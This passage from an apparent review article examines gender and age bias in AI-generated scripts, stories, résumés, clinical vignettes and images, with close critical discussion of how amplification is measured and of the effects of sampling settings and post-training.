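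The scripts give men most of the leading parts, including in roles that people associate with women, such as cooking, shopping and minding children. They also put some women into roles that people associate with men, so they don't simply exaggerate the usual division of labour. Compared with the models' direct answers, the scripts have more male protagonists and smaller differences between roles. The most male and most female roles are about 50 percentage points apart in the scripts and about 80 points apart in the direct answers.

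### The language of the prompt

The average of 66 percent also hides large differences between languages.

| Language and country in the prompt | Male share, direct answers | Male share, scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Swahili, Kenya | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| English, United States | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| English, India | 46.6% | 51.3% |
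| English, Kenya | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| English, Nigeria | 43.0% | 51.3% |

With English prompts, the scripts had almost as many women as men. Testing only in English would have missed most of the effect, and the overall average must come largely from the other languages. The four English figures for scripts agree to the first decimal place, which would be a remarkable coincidence given that each is based on thousands of scripts. Perhaps the analysis did not fully separate the English scripts by country. That would make the comparison between countries in English unreliable, but it would not affect the contrast between English and Hindi.

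In Hausa, the change from direct answers to scripts was not statistically significant, and it was only slightly larger than with English prompts about Nigeria. Grammar alone cannot explain this, because Hausa pronouns distinguish women from men, unlike Yoruba and Swahili pronouns. The wording of the prompt might have contributed. In the example that Kazemi and colleagues print, the Hausa prompt asks for a video about several Nigerians working as doctors, while the versions in the other languages ask for a video about one. But leaving out scripts about groups hardly changed the study's overall result, so the plural wording is at best part of the explanation.

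The size of the male shift is less certain than its direction. On a scale from −2 to +2, scripts were on average 0.72 points more male than direct answers. But direct answers could be moderate, while a script whose protagonist had a clear gender had to score −2 or +2. When the researchers converted the direct answers to the three values that scripts could take, the difference fell to 0.54 and was only borderline significant. They also sampled the scripts at a temperature of 0.3, which turns a 70 percent chance of "he" over "she" into about 94 percent. At a higher temperature, the shares for individual roles might be closer to even.

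The survey had only 30 American respondents, although the close match with labour statistics makes their answers more credible. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, and fewer than a quarter of them were women. The study is good evidence that a model can answer a question about gender roles accurately and then write text that doesn't match its answer, and that this mismatch depends on the language. It is weaker evidence for any particular percentage. The shift towards men also contrasts with *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), which uses prompts that name no country, ranks story characters by occupation, and finds more women than expected.

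### Asking for balance or realism

If a model has learned who usually does a job, a user might hope to correct its scripts by adding an instruction. Kazemi and colleagues tried three such instructions. The first asked for balanced representation across genders, the second told the model not to default to a male protagonist, and the third told it to match the real demographics of the role in the country named.

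In every model except UlizaLlama3, which was adapted to Swahili, both the request for balance and the instruction not to default to male protagonists produced more women than the survey would suggest. They also disrupted the pattern across roles. The correlation between GPT-5.1's scripts and the survey was 0.45 without any instruction, but fell to −0.22 with the request for balance and to −0.09 with the instruction about male protagonists. A negative correlation means that women became somewhat more common in the roles that respondents associated with men.

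In these two cases, the models were not asked to match the survey. A perfectly balanced set of scripts would have had the same share of women in every role, and so no correlation with the survey. The loss of correlation is therefore partly what the researchers requested, but the overshoot is a failure even by the instructions' standard.

The realism instruction is a better test, and it did not help. Depending on the model, it changed the correlation with the survey by between −0.19 and +0.01. A model writing a single script cannot make its protagonist 30 percent female, but it could have given each role to the gender that usually does it, and that alone should have raised the correlation. The models' direct answers show that they had most of the information they needed to do this. The experiment did not include an irrelevant instruction for comparison, so some of the changes may come from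 adding any extra sentence to the prompt. The experiment gives little support to the idea that users can make scripts reflect a country by asking for accuracy, whether or not matching the country is the right aim.

### How associations pass from training text to output

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the scripts lean male because the models learned from films, television and similar material. This would explain why a model can answer questions accurately but write inaccurate scripts. A question about who does the shopping resembles discussions of housework, while a request for a film scene resembles screenplays, so the two prompts make different continuations likely. Developers keep most of their training data secret, so this explanation is inferred from the models' output.

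UlizaLlama3 is a Llama model that its developers adapted using conversations mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only one of the eight models whose scripts shifted towards women, by a borderline 0.26 points. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same Llama generation, shifted towards men by 0.75 points. The training conversations may explain this difference, but the two models also differ in language, which could account for some of it.

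To show that training text causes such differences, a researcher has to change the text and keep the rest the same. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They collected 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019 and sorted them by decade. They then fine-tuned three existing models (trained them further on a smaller body of text) separately on each decade's novels. The seven versions of each model had the same starting point and training method, but different novels.

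The researchers had every version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and used GPT-4 to classify the gender in the answers. Many answers didn't indicate a gender. The table gives the percentage of answers with a woman in the role for the first and last decades.

| Model | CEO, 1950s → 2010s | Homemaker, 1950s → 2010s | Nurse, 1950s → 2010s |
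|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8 → 22 | 50 → 18 | 74 → 76 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 20 → 22 | 34 → 16 | 82 → 74 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 → 30 | 32 → 28 | 76 → 76 |

Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise the rise in female CEOs in Llama's answers. With 50 answers per decade, though, the rise is from four women to eleven, which could almost be chance, and Gemini's answers barely changed between the two decades. Llama's fall in female homemakers, from 25 answers to nine, is stronger evidence. Nurses remained mostly women in all three models, for novels from both the start and the end of the period.

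The differences between decades are hard to explain without the novels, so the experiment supports the claim that changing the training text can change the gender patterns in the output. It is less clear how much of each answer came from the novels. The term "CEO" was missing from the vocabulary in the researchers' word-embedding analysis of the 1950s novels, yet the Llama version trained on those novels made 60 percent of its CEOs men. That result must have come from the model's earlier training, from related passages about bosses and company presidents, or from both. The three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning, which the researchers took as evidence that the books matter more than a model's design or initial training. The similarity could equally come from pretraining text that the models share. Since each model had only one version per decade, some of the difference between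 decades may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

Bestsellers are a selective baseline. A model trained on 1950s novels may reflect what publishers sold in that decade rather than who ran companies or cleaned houses.

A word in the prompt can activate an association the model has learned, even when the word has nothing to do with the person being described. Researchers call this *semantic leakage*. For example, a model may continue "He likes yellow. He works as" with "school bus driver". To test whether models are just guessing what sort of man likes yellow, Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave the preference to a different person, using prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". In all nine models, Michael's food was still closer in meaning to koalas than chance would predict, and in four of them the effect was larger than when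 both sentences were about the same man.

They then did the same with gender, using 124 things that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. The prompt said that someone either "shopped at" the store (the direct version) or only "walked past" it (the indirect version). A control prompt mentioned only a person walking down the street. The model then had to state the person's likely gender. Things associated with women raised the share of female answers from 14.2 percent in the control to 34.8 percent in the indirect version. Averaged over all 124 things, the indirect version shifted answers toward the stereotype 73 percent as much as the direct version did.

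Chen and colleagues also measured the effect directly in word probabilities, comparing how likely a model was to begin the next sentence with a female word such as "She" or a male one such as "He". They used only the four models without post-training, because the post-trained versions gave such words almost no probability at that point. Compared with the control, shopping at a store or otherwise engaging with the thing multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 on average, and merely having the thing nearby multiplied them by about 1.9. The association was therefore already present after pretraining.

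A woman buying lipstick is some evidence of a link between cosmetics shops and women. Walking past the shop is almost no evidence of anyone's gender, since anyone can use the pavement. A model that infers a woman from it is more likely to be reflecting which words appear together in its training text than who walks down streets, or even who people think does. That text can differ from all four baselines. The experiments used very short English prompts, and most of the models were small. In a full story, a barbershop, a wedding and a hardware store might each affect the protagonist's gender differently, so the effect could be larger, smaller or close to zero.

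## Amplification: when text exaggerates a difference

Amplification occurs when a model's stories make the gender difference between jobs look larger than it is in the labour statistics. Stories in which half the lorry drivers are women also depart from the statistics, but they make lorry drivers and nurses look more alike than they are. Amplification can be hard to identify because stories can raise the share of women in every job and still exaggerate the difference between one job and another.

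### Level, gap and ranking

For a single role, such as nurse in the hypothetical town, one comparison with the baseline is enough to identify amplification. For a set of roles, stories can differ from the baseline in three ways. The *level* is women's average share across the roles. The *gap* is the difference in women's share between roles, such as nurses and engineers. The *ranking* is the order of the roles from most to least female. Stories amplify an occupational stereotype when they widen the gap and keep the ranking.

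In this invented example, the ranking stays the same and the level rises:

| | Baseline | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Women among the nurses | 87% | 99% |
| Women among the engineers | 15% | 40% |
| Level | 51% | 69.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 72 | 59 |
| Gap in log-odds | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The log-odds of a share *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so they are zero at 50 percent and grow without limit as the share approaches 100. The baseline nurses have log-odds of ln(0.87/0.13), or 1.90, and the engineers have log-odds of −1.73, so the gap is about 3.6. The stories narrow the gap in percentage points but widen it in log-odds, because men fall from 13 in every 100 nurses to one.

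Neither scale is wrong. Among 100 nurses and 100 engineers, the baseline has 28 people in a job that their gender seldom does (13 male nurses and 15 female engineers), and the stories have 41 (1 male nurse and 40 female engineers). By that count the stories are less stereotyped than the baseline, but male nurses are much rarer in them. When the scales disagree, researchers should report the shares themselves and say which scale their conclusion depends on.

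With many roles, researchers can fit a line:

log-odds(*t*) = α + β × log-odds(*b*)

Here *b* is women's share of a role in the baseline and *t* is their share in the text. A slope β above 1 means the text widens the gap. The constant α gives the shift for a role that is evenly split in the baseline. In the example β is about 1.4 and α about 2.0, so an occupation evenly split in the baseline would be 88 percent female in the stories. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this form to compare a model's stories with the model's own probabilities.

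An overall rise or fall in the share of female characters can by itself make the gap look smaller in percentage points. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that full post-training multiplied the odds of a female character by 3.14 in OLMo 3, a model with public training data. Applied to the invented baseline, the same multiplier would raise 87 percent to 95 and 15 percent to 36. The gap would shrink from 72 points to about 60, but it would not change in log-odds.

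Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the usual measure of amplification, in a study of models that label photographs. For each activity, they took the gender that held the majority in the training photographs and compared its share there with its share in the model's labels for new photographs. The mean amplification over *N* activities is

*A* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*t*ₘ − *b*ₘ)

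where *b*ₘ and *t*ₘ are the majority gender's shares in the training data and in the predictions. Women were 66 percent of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84 percent in the predictions, an amplification of 18 points. The average over all activities was about 5 points, though fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Applied to the invented stories, the formula gives +12 for nurses and −25 for engineers, an average of −6.5.

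Some later work uses "amplification" for a change in level. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, define it as the average change in women's share, whichever gender holds the majority. Their formula gives +18.5 for the invented stories. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image models, uses an "amplification gap" to measure how far women's share falls below their share in labour statistics. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the shortfall was 27 points overall and 41 points in jobs associated with women. Because the shortfall was larger in those jobs, the images narrowed the difference in women's share between them and other jobs, at least in percentage points.

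Averages can also hide a gap. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper about the model Gopher, scores each occupation by the logarithm of the ratio between its female and male word probabilities. The average score can be zero even if every occupation leans heavily female or male, so the paper also averages the absolute values of the scores.

### How sampling exaggerates what a model has learned

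A model can amplify a difference without having learned anything more biased than its training data. Suppose that at the point where a story needs a pronoun, the training text has "he" 60 percent of the time and "she" 40 percent, and the model has learned exactly these probabilities. If the software always picks the likelier word, a method called greedy decoding, every story will have "he". If it samples at a temperature *T*, the probability of each word *i* becomes

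*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "he" is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), so about 69 percent of the stories will have "he".

For a choice between two words, the temperature multiplies the log-odds by 1/*T*, so it acts like the slope β and leaves α at zero. A temperature below 1 keeps an evenly split role evenly split and moves every other role away from 50 percent. This can rule out sampling as the whole explanation in some cases. A temperature below 1 could help turn 87 percent into 99, but it could not raise the share of female engineers from 15 percent to 40.

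Another common setting, top-*p*, drops the least likely words before the software picks one. With *p* at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 0.9. If "he" has a probability of 0.95 and "she" has 0.05, "he" reaches the limit alone, so a woman who would otherwise appear in one story out of 20 never appears.

The effect of sampling settings on whole stories is harder to predict, since a name or a beard may establish a character's gender well before the first pronoun. Thaler and colleagues generated over three million short texts with three OLMo models under four sampling settings. The settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share. Che and colleagues found that greedy decoding raised the share of women in stories by Qwen2.5-7B only from 78.6 to 81.7 percent.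 Both results are weak evidence about the gap between roles, because they concern women's overall share, in which a rise in female nurses and a fall in female engineers can largely cancel out.

Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the software has to decide which words to keep as well as which to draw. By default, one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps the draws that had the highest probabilities. If "she" has a probability of 0.3 in some blank and is drawn, the software will probably discard it, and the next draw may well be "he".

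Across 60 occupations, LLaDA's stories had a slope of 1.80 against the model's own probabilities. Part of this came from the temperature of 0.5 used in the main experiments. Discarding added 0.28 to the slope, measured against a version of the rule that ignores which word came up. Raising the temperature doesn't remove the exaggeration, because the default rule's slope stayed above 1.4 at every setting from 0.3 to 1.3.

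In the paper, LLaDA gave a 66 percent probability to a female protagonist in stories about a manager, but only 21 percent of the finished stories had one. This is a shift towards men, since exaggerating the majority would have produced more than 66 percent women. Che and colleagues attribute such shifts to the order in which LLaDA writes. It first fills the blanks it is most confident about, and those words make a male pronoun more likely later. When they had the software choose the pronoun first, it could either follow the model's probabilities or come within 1.4 points of an even split.

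Most chatbots write from left to right, so the details of LLaDA's rule don't apply to them. But their stories also depend on both the model and its sampling settings, so a difference from the training data may not be a bias the model learned.

### Age in images, word associations and résumés

Measuring differences in age avoids the choice between percentage points and log-odds, because a gap in years means the same thing at 30 as at 50. The résumés in which ChatGPT made women 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation come from a much larger study by Guilbeault and colleagues in *Nature*. They also examined nine language models and nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They used the US census as their baseline.

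For the Google part of the study, the researchers searched for images of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the gender and age of the faces. Women looked younger than men, both in ordinary searches and in searches that named a gender, such as "female doctor". In sales, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but in Google's images the men looked older.

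The work on the nine language models examined associations between words and didn't have any model write text. In GPT-2 Large, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. The other eight models had a similar pattern. This is strong evidence that the association between women and youth is widespread in online text, but it doesn't show how old a model would make a woman in a story.

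In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés. Most prompts included one of 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women's résumés gave lower ages than the men's and graduation dates 1.3 years later. In another set, the prompt gave no name and asked ChatGPT to supply a gender. The men were still 1.3 years older, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of names.

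The census shows no systematic age gap, so even 1.6 years counts as amplification relative to it, though not relative to the much larger gap among celebrities on IMDb. The census comparison is limited because Guilbeault and colleagues had no census figures that combined age and gender for individual occupations. They compared whole industries and the workforce as a whole, while the résumé gap is between women and men in the same occupation. If women entered some of the 54 occupations recently, they may be younger than their male colleagues there, and part of the 1.6-year gap would be accurate.

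ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and this advantage was greater for men, although young women scored better than young men. The effects were small. With occupation and name held constant, each year of age added about 0.04 points, so twenty years made a difference of less than one point. Those differences might still change which candidates an employer interviews if it only interviews the top few.

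The project also included an experiment on people, using image search rather than generated text. It randomly assigned 459 Americans to search Google for pictures of occupations or, in the control group, of unrelated things such as apples. After uploading a picture of a woman, participants estimated the average age in the occupation to be 1.75 years lower than the control group did. After uploading a picture of a man, they estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. Participants chose which pictures to upload, so the gender of the person pictured was not randomly assigned.

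### Warmth and competence

*Blaming the biased bot?*, an In-Mind essay on gender bias in generated content, points out that it is difficult to tell whether models exaggerate stereotypes about character or only reflect them, because no census records traits such as how kind engineers are. Text by people can serve as the baseline instead. Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, summarises a study by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, of ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT models. Wölfle and Schmuck looked at warmth and competence, which are close to the communal and agentic traits that people associate with women and men. They found that the stereotypical differences were larger in ChatGPT's output than in content by people.

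This is amplification in the strict sense, measured against a human baseline, and a stronger claim than the finding that GPT-3's stories resembled published fiction. Lee gives the direction of the result but not its size, and size is hard to interpret for traits, which have their own scale problem. Researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose women in human stories score 0.3 points higher for warmth than men on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. If a model's stories have the same 0.3-point difference but a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised difference doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

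The doubling reflects a real difference between the two sets of stories. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman is warmer than a randomly chosen man 58 percent of the time in the human stories and 66 percent of the time in the model's. Cold women and warm men are rarer in the model's stories. A model could therefore amplify a stereotype about character just by making its characters more uniform. This is a real possibility because GPT-3.5's stories varied less than human ones on the same prompts. A study of traits should report the averages and the spread separately, so that readers can see which changed.

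### Patients in clinical vignettes

Medicine has better baselines than personality, because epidemiologists count how many women and men have a disease. A clinical vignette is a short description of an invented patient, which teachers use to train and examine medical students. Sorich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write vignettes for 18 medical conditions. They used ten wordings of the prompt, all specifying a US population, and ran each wording 100 times per condition on each model, for 36,000 vignettes in total. They subtracted the published share of women among patients from the share in the vignettes.

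The median difference was −27 points for o3-mini and −23 for DeepSeek-R1, so women were missing from many of the vignettes. This median could come from a lower share of women in all conditions or from a set of conditions that mostly affect men. Both models consistently overrepresented whichever gender has the condition more often, which is the result relevant to amplification. The difference was greater than 20 points for 10 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1.

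The 20-point threshold probably misses some exaggeration. If women are 90 percent of the patients with a disease, a model that makes every patient a woman is off by only 10 points, so the disease falls below the threshold even though the error in log-odds would be infinite.

Sorich and colleagues suggest that the models may write a prototypical case each time, whereas the researchers wanted a representative sample. If 60 percent of people with a disease are men, a doctor asked to describe one patient might reasonably choose a man. If 100 doctors do the same, all 100 patients are men, even though each doctor knows the correct figure. Greedy decoding has the same effect on pronouns. In a small sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often mentioned that a condition was more common in some group but never mentioned actual rates, which fits this explanation.

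Whether this is a problem depends on how the vignettes are used. A single vignette about a typical patient is fine, but a bank of several hundred questions in which nearly every patient with a given disease has the same gender would give students a false impression of who gets it. Sorich and colleagues did not test whether such vignettes change clinical decisions. They suggest including the earlier cases in the prompt or asking for the real distribution, but they did not try either, and asking for realism did not help in the script experiment by Kazemi and colleagues.

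It is also unclear whether reasoning reduces bias. On a word-association test, o3 gave much less stereotyped answers than GPT-4.1. In the vignettes, however, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly on gender as GPT-4 had in an earlier study, where 12 of the 18 conditions passed the same threshold. Sorich and colleagues think reasoning may even increase the exaggeration, because the model brings up the association before it chooses a patient. They couldn't test this because they had no version of either model with reasoning switched off.

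### Mismatched prompts and training data

When researchers compare a model's output with its training data, the model may appear to amplify a difference because they are comparing unlike things. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed how much this can matter for images in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with the training pictures whose captions mention those occupations. For engineers, women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures and 10 percent of the generated ones.

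Many of the captions stated a gender, however, and the prompts did not. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Explicit gender words accompanied 68 percent of the training pictures of female mechanics and 30 percent of those of male mechanics. Captions without such words resemble the prompts more closely, and for engineers, women appeared in about 10 percent of the pictures with those captions, the same as in the generated pictures. Seshadri and colleagues recalculated the average amplification with increasingly similar captions and prompts:

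| Comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the objection look stronger than it is. When a caption contains "female", the model only has to follow the instruction, and it did so 98 percent of the time. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points, still a small fraction of 12.57, so most of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch.

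The same mismatch must affect text to some extent, since writers specify "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse". Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo with its public pretraining corpus, Dolma. In Dolma, only 28 of 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. Without post-training, OLMo produced an even lower share of women, which Thaler and colleagues call amplification. But some of Dolma's female engineers appear there because a writer thought their gender worth mentioning, and a prompt such as "On a typical day, the engineer" doesn't indicate that the engineer's gender is noteworthy.

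Thaler and colleagues also counted gender differently in the corpus and the model's output. In Dolma, they looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation, so "She called a plumber" links plumbers with women. In the model's output, they kept a text only if all its gendered words had the same gender, so they would exclude a story about a female engineer and her father. These different rules could create a difference between corpus and output even if the model had copied the corpus perfectly, and the direction of that error is hard to guess.

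The objection doesn't apply in the same way to comparisons with the census, disease prevalence or human writing. A person who asks for a picture of an engineer gets a woman one time in ten, whatever the captions looked like. The mismatch helps explain this, and it may mean that training didn't exaggerate the difference. Seshadri and colleagues themselves say that comparisons with training data and with the real world answer different questions.

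For chatbots, post-training could also introduce a difference. Gadhia and colleagues searched the examples used in OLMo 3's first stage of post-training and found 7.7 percent more female words than male ones. They consider that surplus too small to explain the large rise in female characters. A mismatch between prompts and pretraining text can't explain the rise either, because the pretraining was the same before and after post-training.

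A fair test for text would give a model real passages from its pretraining data, cut off just before the first word that reveals a person's gender, and compare its probabilities with the words that followed. Lucy and Bamman came fairly close to this when they had GPT-3 continue sentences from novels and compared the results with the books. However, they reported a correlation, which can be high whether the differences in the model's stories are half or twice the size of those in the novels. If a model's probabilities matched the passages and its stories still exaggerated the gender difference between nurses and engineers, the cause would have to be the sampling, the post-training, or the difference between what people write and what users ask for.

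## Who appears: more women in some texts, men or no gender in others

Published studies disagree about what share of the characters in generated text are women. In some, models write far more women than labour statistics would suggest, while in others they write mostly men or characters with no stated gender. GPT-4o appears in studies of both kinds, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement.

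### More women, in the usual order

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* prompted ten models from the GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma and Llama families to write the opening of a story about someone with a given occupation, including the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations, every one in a new conversation. A program inferred the character's gender from the name, and its results agreed with manual labels for 98.8 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories.

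Women were at least 80 percent of the main characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached 80 percent in only five. Depending on the model, men's average share was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share in US labour statistics. It was 19 to 35 points below the figures from a 2003 study by Kennison and Trofe, in which people rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women. Women were also the majority of main characters in some jobs that are evenly split or lean slightly male, such as lawyer.

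The order of the occupations changed much less. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of occupation pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o's ranking had a tau of 0.57 with the human ratings and 0.54 with the labour statistics. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest values, 0.46 and 0.34. All ten models' rankings were closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics, and the researchers conclude that models reflect people's perceptions more than the actual workforce.

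For GPT-4o, at least, the difference is very small. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.57 means that two rankings agree on about 78 pairs in 100, and 0.54 means 77. The labour statistics are also cruder than the ratings. For example, they give one figure for writers and authors, which the ratings separate, and merged categories make a close match harder. The agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared all ten with the same two flawed lists. It is safer to conclude that the models rank jobs by gender in the usual order, on which American beliefs and labour statistics largely agree.

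Kendall's tau also doesn't measure how far apart the jobs are. Nurses rank above engineers whether women are 99 percent of the nurses and 98 percent of the engineers, or 99 percent and 2 percent. The "same stereotypes" of the title therefore refers to the order of jobs by women's share. That share rose, but the rankings don't show whether the models also widened the gaps between jobs.

### What post-training contributes

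*More Women, Same Stereotypes* attributes the surplus of women to post-training, in which developers may have overcorrected for an old imbalance. Its evidence is that men were the protagonists in 82 percent of stories by GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, before such training was common. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o, was trained on different text and was not trained to follow instructions, so it treats a request for a story as a passage to continue. Any of these differences could change who appears.

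Gadhia and colleagues made a much better comparison by testing one model, OLMo 3, at four points in its training. They asked each version for short narratives about a person in one of 15 occupations, without stating a gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers as after pretraining alone. They rose to 2.77 times the pretraining odds after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to the 3.14 times already mentioned after a last stage that rewards solutions a program can check.

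Post-training therefore probably adds women, at least in this model, but it did not create the whole surplus. Even without post-training, OLMo 3 wrote a higher share of women than US labour statistics show in nearly all of the 84 occupations that the researchers screened. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it mentioned filling in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, and Gao and Kreiss found that prompts that mention gender make "he" less likely. Stating that the person had been to university doubled the odds that the person was a woman, while a higher temperature lowered those odds.

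The size of the post-training effect is uncertain. A model without post-training can't reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the beginning of a text to continue, but gave the later versions a request. The prompt wording therefore changed at the first stage of post-training, where almost three-quarters of the total rise in log-odds occurred. The wording stayed the same across the later stages, but the confidence intervals overlap so widely that the further rises could be due to chance.

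Before post-training, the older OLMo model that Thaler and colleagues tested wrote about a smaller share of women than the workforce has. Post-training raised that share too. The model's starting point may differ from OLMo 3's because the two teams used different prompts, or because the models learned from different text. OLMo 3's training text may have included a fair amount written by chatbots.

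The training examples don't explain the rise. They contain only slightly more female words than male ones, and when the first-stage examples mention one of the 15 occupations, the worker is usually a man. A model that copied these proportions would be unlikely to start writing about more female engineers.

However, averages over a whole set of examples may be misleading. According to *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), current models given little direction often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias and reuse a small stock of other names, places and jobs. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training, only about 3,053 contain any of the 11 unusual words that mark this stock, but those stories have a disproportionate influence on what the model writes. A small group of examples about women might have a similar effect, though nobody has shown that it does.

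Repeated names also make large samples less informative than they look. If a model gives most of its engineers one of three names, 75 stories about engineers contain far fewer than 75 separate choices of gender.

In OLMo 3, the ranking of jobs by how often the worker was a woman persisted after post-training. Pooled over the four versions, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds that a carpenter was.

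### Girls who play football

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked three OpenAI models to imagine who had written a sentence and to give the writer's name, age and gender. The 20 pairs of sentences imitated young schoolchildren's writing, including spelling mistakes. In one pair, a child's favourite toy is either a doll called Molly or a Superman figure. In another, the child wants to become either a nurse or a firefighter. Three control pairs stated the writer's gender. Each model answered ten times per sentence.

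The models assigned nearly all the feminine sentences to girls, and many of the masculine ones too. GPT-3.5 chose a girl ten times out of ten for both the future firefighter and the child who practises football with a cousin called Michael. In one of the control sentences, the writer draws a self-portrait as a boy with blond curls. GPT-3.5 assigned it to a girl nine times out of ten, and afterwards gave diversity as a reason in five of those cases.

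Fulgu and Capraro think that post-training taught the models to put girls in boys' roles but not the reverse. The pattern fits, but they tested only finished models, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence about how it was trained.

They also had no human answers for comparison and counted "boy" as the expected answer for every masculine sentence. Plenty of girls like blue or play football, while few boys write about buying a skirt, so even an accurate guesser would assign more masculine sentences to girls than feminine ones to boys. This can't explain the result for the self-portrait, where the sentence contains the answer.

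*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested ten newer models from nine companies on the same 40 sentences. The table shows how often each model went against the stereotype, counting each "non-binary" answer as half. The first three rows come from the original study.

| Model | Feminine sentences assigned to boys | Masculine sentences assigned to girls |
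|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 25.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.8% | 19.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 31.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% |

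Only Mistral Small 4 clearly shows the old asymmetry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows it too, but the difference is not significant when the three control pairs are excluded. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen show the reverse, and the other five models show no significant difference. The original findings mostly don't hold for this task, which fits Capraro's caution, quoted in *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* (Dolan, 2026), that they might not hold for today's models.

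The reversals seem to come from a few sentences. Qwen3.6's scores vary so much across the feminine sentences that it probably assigned about five of the 20 to a boy nearly every time and the rest to a girl. With so few sentences, a handful of odd ones can determine which way a model appears to lean.

All ten newer models still followed the stereotype in most of their answers, for both feminine and masculine sentences. But they assigned feminine sentences to boys more often than any of the three older models had. Fulgu and Capraro had found boys in girls' roles missing, so the newer models have moved at least a little toward including them.

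Both studies also tested a norm about whom to protect. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it was acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 always answered 1 when the victim was a woman, but its answers averaged 4.2 when the victim was a man. For torture, the victim's gender made little difference. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rank the moral violations, the gender difference disappeared.

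This pattern was much more consistent in newer models than the guesses about schoolchildren. Six of the ten newer models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. GPT-5.5, for example, gave average ratings of 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. Mistral Small 4 showed a significant difference only for torture, which it also rated as more acceptable when the victim was a man. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 to every question, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Bolzoni and Capraro point out that people in earlier experiments were also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. The models may therefore reflect a norm that was already in human writing, whether or not post-training also contributed.

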